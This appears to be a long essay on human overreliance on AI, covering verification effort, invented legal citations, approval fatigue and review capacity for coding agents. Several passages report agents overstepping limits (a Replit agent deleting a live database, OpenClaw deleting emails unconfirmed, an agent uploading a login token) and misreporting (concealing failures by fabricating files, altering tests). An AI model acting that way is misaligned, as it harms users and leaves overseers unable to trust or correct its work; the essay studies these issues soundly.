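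An AI's answer to a maze is unusually easy to verify because a route is hard to find but easy to follow. Fok and Weld expect a small change to the task to remove this advantage. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, a highlighted route to one exit would not help, because the user would still have to find the routes to the other two. The AI would need to show the shortest route to each exit.

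Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 decision tasks from earlier studies, which records whether a person and an AI working together did better than either would alone. The pair did better in all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification, including the maze task, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the pair also did better when the person saw just the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. The difference is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known.

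Their argument also implies limits on what design can achieve. No explanation lets a judge verify today whether a defendant will commit another crime. Many other decisions depend on predictions, or on facts that neither the person nor the AI has.

Fok and Weld also object to grading reliance by its outcome, as most experiments do. They say that if an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60% of the time, accepting the AI's answer is the right strategy even when that answer is wrong. By the same reasoning, a user who skips a check because errors really are rare and do little harm has made a good decision, although an experiment that grades by outcome would still count any error they accept as overreliance.

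### Finished answers with sources at the end

With a list of search results, the user has to open a page and find the answer in it. A chatbot gives a single finished answer, so the user can skip the source. Many chatbots put links below the answer, which makes checking easier, but users still have to open them.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how much links in an AI's responses help users. They gave 308 people eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its responses included an explanation, three links, both or neither. The researchers asked participants not to search the web themselves.

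| What Theta's response included | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Many participants would probably have given the same wrong answers without Theta.

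When Theta provided links, participants opened at least one in 25.8% of cases. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened any and 45 did so every time. This fits the cost-benefit rule, since participants who opened a link spent about 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who didn't, and everyone received the same $3.75. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT and opened sources at a rate of 63.8%, but Kim and colleagues caution that thinking aloud can itself change behavior.

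Opening a link often failed to reveal the error, even though the links were real and generally accurate. In terms of the rule, d was low and c was high. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. Part of that difference may come from the kind of person who opens links.

Links can reassure people who never open them. Several participants wrote that the presence of sources made Theta more credible. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised people's average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, even though they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Kim and colleagues suspect that fake or useless links could make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it. They didn't test this, because all the links in their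 experiment were relevant.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so people could have spotted those errors without opening anything. For example, Theta's explanation for one question put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, but gave populations of around 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A few seconds of arithmetic would have shown that the share is about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Other features of those three questions may account for part of the gap.

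Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could highlight contradictions and place sources above the explanation. Both changes would make checking easier. Cognitive forcing instead makes it take more effort to accept an answer.

### Accepting code with one key

Programmers can often accept a suggestion by pressing one key, and some tools have a button that accepts every change at once. Accepting then takes the same effort whether the tool has changed two lines or two thousand, while checking takes more effort as the amount of code grows.

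Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, measured how much time checking takes. They watched 21 programmers use an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types, in sessions that averaged 12 minutes. The programmers then went through a recording and labelled what they were doing at each moment. They spent 22.4% of the time verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. Everything the tool added to their work, including verifying, waiting for and editing suggestions, took 51.5%.

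These programmers spent a lot of time checking suggestions, but they postponed some checks. In 61 cases they accepted a suggestion before thinking it through, either because code is easier to read once it is in the file or because they wanted to see what Copilot would suggest next. They went on to edit such suggestions 53% of the time, compared with 18% for suggestions they had verified first, so a record of acceptances would overstate how much code they kept unexamined. The 22.4% figure is a poor guide to current practice, because Copilot then suggested a few lines at a time and coding agents now write whole features.

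Many of these agents write a plan for the user to approve before they start. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about such plans. Six said they skimmed the plans, limited their reading time or simply approved them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the result later. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another skipped a section of a plan and later found that reading it would have saved 30 minutes.

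Felder and colleagues then built a tool that lets users question a plan's assumptions and comment on individual parts. In a test with 16 developers, people using it raised more points about what the software should do and how to verify it, and they spent longer on the review. The rule can explain this, because when each check takes less effort, more checks are worth making, so the total time can go up.

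People act on how much time and effort they think something will take, and they can misjudge how AI affects their time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial they ran for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their completion time by 24% and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

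The trial suggests why people might undervalue checking, though it doesn't show how much of the extra time was spent on it. People who wrongly believe a tool is saving them time may see each check as giving up some of that saving, and may not connect later repairs with the answer they accepted.

The slowdown is probably out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that more recent models speed developers up.

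People may still overestimate how much time AI saves them, even if it no longer slows them down, but nobody has measured this well since the earlier trial. In a May 2026 survey, also by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed for how much AI increased the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

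### Invented cases in court

In June 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The brief contained ten invented cases, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, uses to track court decisions dealing with AI-generated falsehoods. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted about 712 decisions in the database in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year. By May 2026 the database listed 1,398. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports more than 2,000 as of 17 November, the latest count.

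The database mostly covers cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It can't include errors that nobody noticed, and it doesn't show what share of all filings contain errors. More people in law also now use AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, who are usually law students working at a firm, used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting invented cases. The number of cases in the database can therefore rise even if lawyers check as carefully as before.

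A lawyer who finds a case in a legal database has the judgment on the screen, which confirms that the case exists. A chatbot can supply the citation alone, so the lawyer has to look up each case to confirm it. If a brief has 30 citations and each takes five minutes to find and read, checking them takes two and a half hours, which could be much of the time the chatbot saved.

The user may not have set out to consult a chatbot. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent case in a High Court dispute. According to the extract in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search.

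But effort alone doesn't explain why lawyers skip these checks, because the penalties can be large. In Charlotin's database, the amounts US courts ordered lawyers to pay in spring 2026 ranged from $1,000 to $17,200. Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, so a five-minute check costs $25, and citing an invented case would lead to a $2,500 fine. If the check would always catch an invented case, it is worth doing whenever the chance of one is above 1%. A lawyer who skips it must think the risk is tiny, think nobody will notice, or not be thinking about the risk at all.

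The risk can be much higher than 1%, even with specialised products. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering. Newer versions may do better, but three decisions from the last days of April 2026 concerned lawyers who submitted invented cases that the database attributes to LexisNexis or CoCounsel products. A respected name may lower the lawyer's estimate of p by more than the product lowers the error rate.

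The person who skips the check also may not be the one most harmed by an error. New Mexico's high court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The client in such an appeal has far more to lose than the lawyer. Lawyers who consider only the risk to themselves will check less than their clients would want.

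### Users who lack the skill to check

Making checks easier doesn't help someone who wouldn't recognise an error. A patient who can't follow a medical paper, for example, gains little from a link to it. Fok and Weld accept that a person can verify an answer only if they know enough about the task to recognise a correct solution. In the rule, a lack of skill lowers d, and when d is zero, a check is worthless even if it takes no time or effort.

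This objection is plausible for the legal cases, because most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. But lack of skill can't explain all of them, because some involve professionals who knew how to look up a case. Among the 50 newest entries in Charlotin's database in early May 2026, 28 concerned people without a lawyer and 18 concerned lawyers. Others involved judges, a prosecutor and an arbitrator. Lack of skill doesn't explain the results of the maze experiments either, since everyone could trace a route and overreliance still changed with the effort and the reward.

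How much skill a check needs also depends on the error. The database separates invented cases, false quotations from real cases, and real cases that a filing misrepresents. Anyone who can search court records can find out whether a case exists, and Hicks describes free tools from the Free Law Project for doing this. Finding a false quotation requires little more than searching the text of the judgment. Making these two kinds of check easier could help people with no legal training.

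Deciding whether a real judgment supports an argument requires reading the judgment as a lawyer would. A better interface can bring up the right passage, but the reader still needs legal training to interpret it. People who represent themselves could ask a lawyer to check, but as Hicks points out, many turned to AI because they couldn't get a lawyer.

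## The view that agents work faster than people can review

On this view, people accept wrong work from AI agents because agents produce work faster than anyone can review it. Effort and skill affect whether a single check is worth making, but someone who supervises an agent also has to fit all the checks into the working day, which may be impossible even if each one is easy. A user with accurate beliefs and good tools would still have to accept much of the work unread.

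People worried about how well humans can supervise machines long before AI agents existed. Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators of automated industrial plants, whose remaining job was to watch the automatic system and take over if it failed. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Experienced operators can change a plant's output smoothly with a few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot the target in one direction and then the other. An operator who has only been watching also needs time to work out what the plant is doing, and may not have that time in an emergency.

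Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on Bainbridge's paper, recommends considering this before relying on a driver to take over a self-driving car in an emergency. Bainbridge also saw that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

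Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effect of watching an automated system in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for car journeys with different amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. People who had relied on full automation took longer to decide for themselves after the failure and had poorer situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening and what it means. The loss was smaller when people had kept part of the decision for themselves. Endsley and Kiris attributed it mainly to people passively receiving information instead of actively working with it.

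People who supervise AI agents often have too much to look at, unlike plant operators, who had too little. But the two problems can occur together, because a user may see hundreds of approval prompts in a day, almost all of them harmless, and a dangerous one is then as rare as a fault in a well-run plant.

### How supervising agents could make people worse at it

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply this history to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They point out that some of an agent's actions are hard or impossible to undo. Reviewing the finished work won't save a deleted file, and nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance. Someone therefore has to supervise the agent while it runs.

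The person who approves an agent's requests is usually the user, who is also trying to get a job done. To judge a single request, the user has to know what the agent is trying to do, what it has already done and what the action might affect. The relevant information includes the agent's written reasoning, the tools it chose, the inputs it gave them and its exchanges with other agents. It appears quickly, and some of it may change or disappear before anyone reads it. Users end up approving one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue.

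Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say supervision gets harder over time because a developer who hands coding to an agent gets less practice, and so becomes less able to spot the agent's mistakes.

They also suggest that careless approvals could affect the agents themselves, even if no developer intends it. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users reject their work. A tired user may approve a plan because its explanation reads well. If that approval counts as a success in training, the training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which will encourage more careless approvals.

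Mitchell and colleagues suggest this feedback loop is possible but give no example of a model that has changed this way. Some evidence supports the first step, that people approve actions without examining them. The second step depends on how companies use approvals in training, which they rarely disclose.

An agent's account of its own work may also leave out what went wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that ran into obstacles concealed their failures, for example by fabricating a file or using a different source when they could not reach the original. This concealment matters most to hurried reviewers, who use the agent's summary to decide what to look at.

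One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first reply explains why adapting may be harder, but not why it would fail. Users could learn which requests need close attention and which need less.

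### Evidence of approval fatigue

Users approve nearly everything that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. A team at Google Cloud has described the same habit among its own developers, who began clicking "Approve" reflexively to keep up with constant small requests.

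A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since almost all requests may be harmless. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans they see, so they don't simply agree to everything. They may read plans more closely than single commands because plans come up less often. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one just to refine it.

Anthropic tested attention more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. In each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

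The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the result, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Some may not have understood it, and others may have thought nothing could go wrong in a test environment. People working on their own projects have more to lose and may be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the experiment to support replacing most prompts with an automated check.

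### The arithmetic of review capacity

Even a reviewer who never gets tired has a limited amount of time. Review can keep up only if

n × m ≤ T

where n is the number of items that need review each day, m is the number of minutes it takes to check one properly, and T is the total number of minutes that reviewers have each day.

Suppose an agent produces 60 code changes a day and each takes 20 minutes to check. Checking them all takes 20 hours. A reviewer with five hours a day can check 15, and the other 45 have to wait, go to another reviewer or go through unchecked. If they all wait, the queue grows by 45 changes a day. The reviewer could instead check all 60 in five hours by spending five minutes on each, but would find fewer errors.

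Beliefs about the agent don't change these totals. A check can be worth the time it takes and still not happen, because other checks have used up the time available. A reviewer who distrusts the agent can make a better choice of which 15 changes to examine, but still can't examine all 60.

The same problem arises outside programming. *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (Tate and Yang, 2026) draws on a panel discussion with people from industry about reviewing AI-generated work. Tate and Yang say someone using AI can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on a subject they know little about, while an expert needs hours to correct it. If a report takes 20 minutes to produce and three hours to review, one person producing reports nonstop keeps nine reviewers busy. Tate and Yang estimate that the author of an advanced draft used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer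 20%, and that these shares have reversed. Reviewers who can't cope sometimes "let it go". These are impressions from a panel, not measurements.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a developer whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents. At 400 lines an hour, reading the new output would take 25 to 50 hours a week. Large organisations can divide the reviewing among more people, but they also have more code to review. AAIF's *Code is cheap proof is the bottleneck* reports that nearly 10,000 pull requests, or proposed sets of code changes, move through the software company Datadog each week. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take about 5,000 hours, the full working week of 125 people. Whether Datadog can manage this depends on how many engineers share the work.

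The strongest objection to the arithmetic is that people control n. An agent that needs approval can wait until the reviewer finishes, and a manager can limit how much work agents produce. Speed therefore causes overreliance only when someone also wants the output quickly. Tate and Yang quote a senior manager who planned to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. In a team like that, the manager decides to let n go up while T goes down.

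Supporters of the pace explanation can answer that speed is a main reason for using agents, so slowing them to a reviewer's pace gives up much of the benefit. But different kinds of time pressure may have different effects. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, a 30-second limit on each question made little difference to how often people followed wrong answers, though participants faced one short question at a time, with no queue building up.

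### Half a million lines in 11 days

The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, shows how large the gap can be. In 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, supervised Claude as it translated all 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs its team, and that much of the work used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

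The table shows how long it would have taken to read that many lines once at different speeds. The speeds are illustrative, and the slowest is about nine seconds per line.

| Reading speed | Total reading time | Reading time per day over 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| 400 lines an hour | 1,339 hours | 122 hours |
| 1,000 lines an hour | 535 hours | 49 hours |
| 2,000 lines an hour | 268 hours | 24 hours |

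At 400 lines an hour, about 15 people would have had to read for eight hours every day. At 2,000 lines an hour, one person would have had to read for about 24 hours a day. These figures are too low because they count the original code rather than the Rust code that replaced it. According to *The Rustification of Bun*, the agents generated more than a million lines of Rust and reached a peak of about 1,300 lines a minute. At 400 lines an hour, it would take more than three hours to read one minute of that peak output.

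Automated checks replaced most of the reading. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes four groups of 16 Claude agents that translated the code in about two days. Each set of changes went through two further AI reviews for faults before it was added. The translated code did not compile at first, meaning the computer could not yet turn it into a working program, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's records, also found a separate set of changes from a security review.

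By July 2026 the software developer Simon Willison had found traces of the Rust version in the copy of Claude Code on his own computer, and he concluded that it was running on millions of devices (Willison, 2026). Accepting code unread is overreliance only if the code is wrong, and even a huge amount of unread code can be mostly right. The port was unusually well suited to automated checking because the old program already defined what the new one should do, whereas a new feature has no existing program to match.

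Ferris and Bonilla studied a project where the substitutes for reading the code were less reliable. A woman with no formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build a platform that she could not have written or reviewed herself, for a healthcare practice. Other agents reviewed the code, while tests and monitoring programs checked the running system. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so missing checks didn't lower the score. In the most serious incident, a monitor wrongly classified a long-running job as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

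Ferris and Bonilla point out that programmers have given up reading code before. When FORTRAN began translating programs into machine instructions in the 1950s, checking every instruction by hand became less practical, and over the following decades engineers developed standard tests and mathematical proofs to check the translation instead. They acknowledge that the comparison has limits, because a coding agent has to guess what an unclear request means and may change the tests that are supposed to check its work.

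### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers had to work out how many robots one person could control at once. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure of this in 2003, which they called fan-out. In its simplest form,

F = N/I + 1

where N is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and I is how long the person needs to deal with it before leaving it again. If a robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can control ten. While the person deals with one robot, the other nine keep working. Later versions of the formula also count the time a robot spends waiting for the operator, including the time the operator needs to work out what has happened to it.

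If an agent runs for 45 minutes and then needs 15 minutes of attention, one person can supervise four such agents at once, a fan-out of four. Some developers work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who usually opens three or four Claude Code sessions at once and checks in when needed, but goes back to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams.

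Supervising a coding agent can be harder than the comparison with robots suggests. A robot's operator mostly needs to know where the robot is and what it should do next, but a code reviewer has to check everything the agent has written since the last review. If an agent writes 2,000 lines in 45 minutes and a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, the review takes five hours and the fan-out is only 1.15. A longer run doesn't raise the fan-out, because it lengthens the review as well as the time the agent can work alone. If the agent wrote the same code in half the time, the fan-out would fall further.

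Agents that direct other agents add to reviewers' work. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight saturation" for the point where agents act faster and on a larger scale than their supervisors can follow. They warn that an organisation can reach this point long before anything visibly goes wrong. The reasoning behind a decision may also be spread over several agents, so a reviewer who reads one agent's log may still not know why the system acted as it did.

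### How people use coding agents

Usage records show people giving agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

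More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to stepping in when needed. The figures don't measure how many mistakes people missed.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests two reasons for the decline: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have gone back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

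The short median turn length weakens the claim that people typically lose track of an agent during a long run. People could still be overloaded, because a few dozen short turns can also produce more code than anyone reads. Of the interruptions Anthropic sampled, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In at least some of these cases, users wanted the agent to go faster.

Data from companies that build their own products on Claude fit the pace explanation better. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests this may be because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, or because complex tasks come from experienced users, who give agents more independence anyway. Some companies may also review the work later, at a stage Anthropic can't see.

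Claude Code required approval for each action by default, and some users may have turned on auto-approve because they found the prompts tedious, even if they had time to review them. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. In August the company began replacing approval prompts with an automated check as the default for individual and team subscribers, so many new users never see the long run of prompts on which the earlier figures are based.

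### Shortcuts in reviewing

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. They found four kinds of oversight:

- setting limits before a task, such as a list of things the agent must never delete;
- planning with the agent and dividing the work into small parts;
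- watching the agent while it works;
- reviewing the result afterwards.

The developers talked most about reviewing results, and rarely watched an agent as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was partly because developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easier to test. Splitting work into small tasks is one way to control the pace, since it limits how much code arrives between reviews.

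Reviewing the agent's code was still hard. Developers found it harder to understand than their own, and one spent a long time looking for where to change a font size. Asking the agent to fix an error could lead it to alter other parts of the program, and the developer then had to review everything again.

Developers coped by taking shortcuts. Many treated the agent's plan as proof of what it had done and checked that short document instead of the code, which works only if the agent follows the plan. One concluded that examining every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast" and put the effort into detailed specifications instead.

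Many also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer imagined never reading the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment shows the danger of this, since participants often missed defects in code that had passed its checks. A third shortcut was to skim the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes for anything that looked wrong.

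The remaining shortcut, trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects, has less to do with speed. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". More time would not have helped much, because the developer did not know enough to judge the code.

One developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects, because colleagues would ask how it worked. Others were happy to let agents run freely on prototypes. Developers seem to review more when more is at stake, but people with no control over their workload could not adjust in this way.

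The interviews explain why people skip parts of a review but don't measure how many errors they miss as a result. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Agents can now take on much larger jobs than in mid-2025, so the small tasks in these interviews probably understate the difficulty of reviewing agents' work today. Passi co-wrote both this study and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which relies on this study for several points about developers, so the two are not independent evidence.

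### Incidents where speed may have mattered

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. About nine days in, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. The agent then wrote that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds" and that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it.

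The main cause of the deletion was that the agent had direct access to the live database, and Lemkin's instruction did not technically prevent it from making changes. The deletion took seconds, so nobody could have stepped in, but a slower agent could have run the same command while Lemkin was looking at something else. The overreliance was in giving the agent a power it should not have had, rather than in reviewing its work too slowly. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

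Speed contributed more to an incident in February 2026, which Reid and colleagues also mention. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, had asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to remove and to wait for confirmation before acting, but it began deleting them without asking. By Yue's account, messages from her phone failed to stop it, and she had to run to the computer it was working on. A person deleting emails one at a time would have deleted far fewer before she got there.

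But the agent should not have been deleting anything. Yue thought the inbox was so large that the software had to condense its record of the conversation and lost the instruction to wait. She also admitted that she had become overconfident after the agent worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. A technical fault and a mistaken expectation made the damage possible, and the agent's speed made it worse.

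Anthropic's internal log of agent mistakes includes one case where an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, or separate lines of work, from a shared code store, and another where an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeager models that did more than the user intended, and doesn't mention speed as a cause. One approval prompt at the right moment could have stopped either action if the user had read it. Review capacity matters more for errors that build up in a lot of unread work, like the faulty backup checks on the healthcare platform, and such errors are less likely to make the news.

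## The view that most reliance on AI is reasonable

The case against alarm about overreliance starts from the idea that accepting most of an AI system's answers unchecked may be the best policy for someone who is right less often than the system. Many current systems outperform the people who check them, and checking everything would use up the time the systems save. Even a good policy will then let some errors through, so no single accepted error shows that the user relied on the system unwisely.

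### A bad outcome and a bad rule

Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by its outcome. They would call it appropriate to accept an AI's answer whenever the AI is likely to do better than the person would. In their example, a patient who sees the best doctor in the world made a good choice even if the result is unlucky.

They use two identical loan applications to show the problem with judging reliance by its results. An AI predicts that neither borrower will default, but one does. Judged by results, the lender was right to accept one prediction and wrong to accept the other, even though the lender had the same information about both borrowers.

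Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, put a similar idea into mathematics. They define a person's reliance level as

γ = Pr(the person chooses the AI's answer | the AI's answer differs from the person's own)

The appropriate level of reliance is the one a perfectly rational person would have with the same information. Overreliance and underreliance are departures above and below that level. Guo and colleagues separately measure what people lose by choosing the wrong answers to accept, even if they accept the right number.

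Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one is right each time. The AI is right on 57 of the 60 familiar questions and 13 of the 40 unusual ones.

| Answers the user accepts | AI errors accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 60 chosen at random | 18 | 54 |
| The 60 on familiar questions | 3 | 84 |

The best rule is to accept the AI's answers only on the familiar questions. But a user who can't tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones should accept every answer. If a warning about overreliance leads this user to reject 40 answers at random, they will accept 12 fewer errors but finish with 16 fewer correct answers. Their level of reliance will be exactly appropriate, because they will accept 60 answers, the same number as under the best rule. Telling people to be more sceptical can therefore do harm unless it also helps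 them see which answers to doubt.

Fok and Weld describe rules that let people rely on AI selectively without checking everything. Experienced photographers leave the exposure to the camera but override it in snow, where it often errs. Someone who knows that a system rarely raises false alarms can accept its alarms and check only the cases where it raises none. These rules fail if people misjudge how their own accuracy compares with the AI's.

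### People and AI against the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper expressed performance differences in standard deviations, which show how large a difference is relative to the usual spread of results.

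People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The second result varied with the task and with whether the person or the AI was stronger.

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
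| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be zero, although the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in that an AI can take over. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

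Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of skill with two tasks from one earlier study, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on both. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help. When they identified birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

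When a person can accept or overrule an AI's answer, the accuracy of the pair is

AI's accuracy + wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled

with each term measured as a share of all answers. Accepting errors can't bring the pair below the AI's own accuracy. In the hotel-review task, people must have spoiled more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. The same people may have accepted many errors too, but they would have done better by accepting everything.

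*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports this pattern. Its AI was right in 75% of trials, and participants who overruled it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Judged by results, participants relied on the AI appropriately in 61.8% to 66.9% of trials, depending on how much information the interface showed. Accepting every answer would have raised that rate to 75%. Participants did better with the more detailed interfaces because they accepted more answers, not because they got better at spotting the wrong ones.

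Most of these experiments predate current chatbots, but newer research has found similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though other features of those experiments could explain this.

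One objection is that the participants had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers in the first analysis and found that most experiments never told people whether their decisions were right. Those that did showed somewhat better joint performance. Explanations were associated with gains when people also received feedback and with losses when they didn't. If the link is causal, people who see the results of their decisions may learn when to overrule an AI, and accepting everything it suggests would no longer be their best rule.

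### Doctors who give AI too little weight

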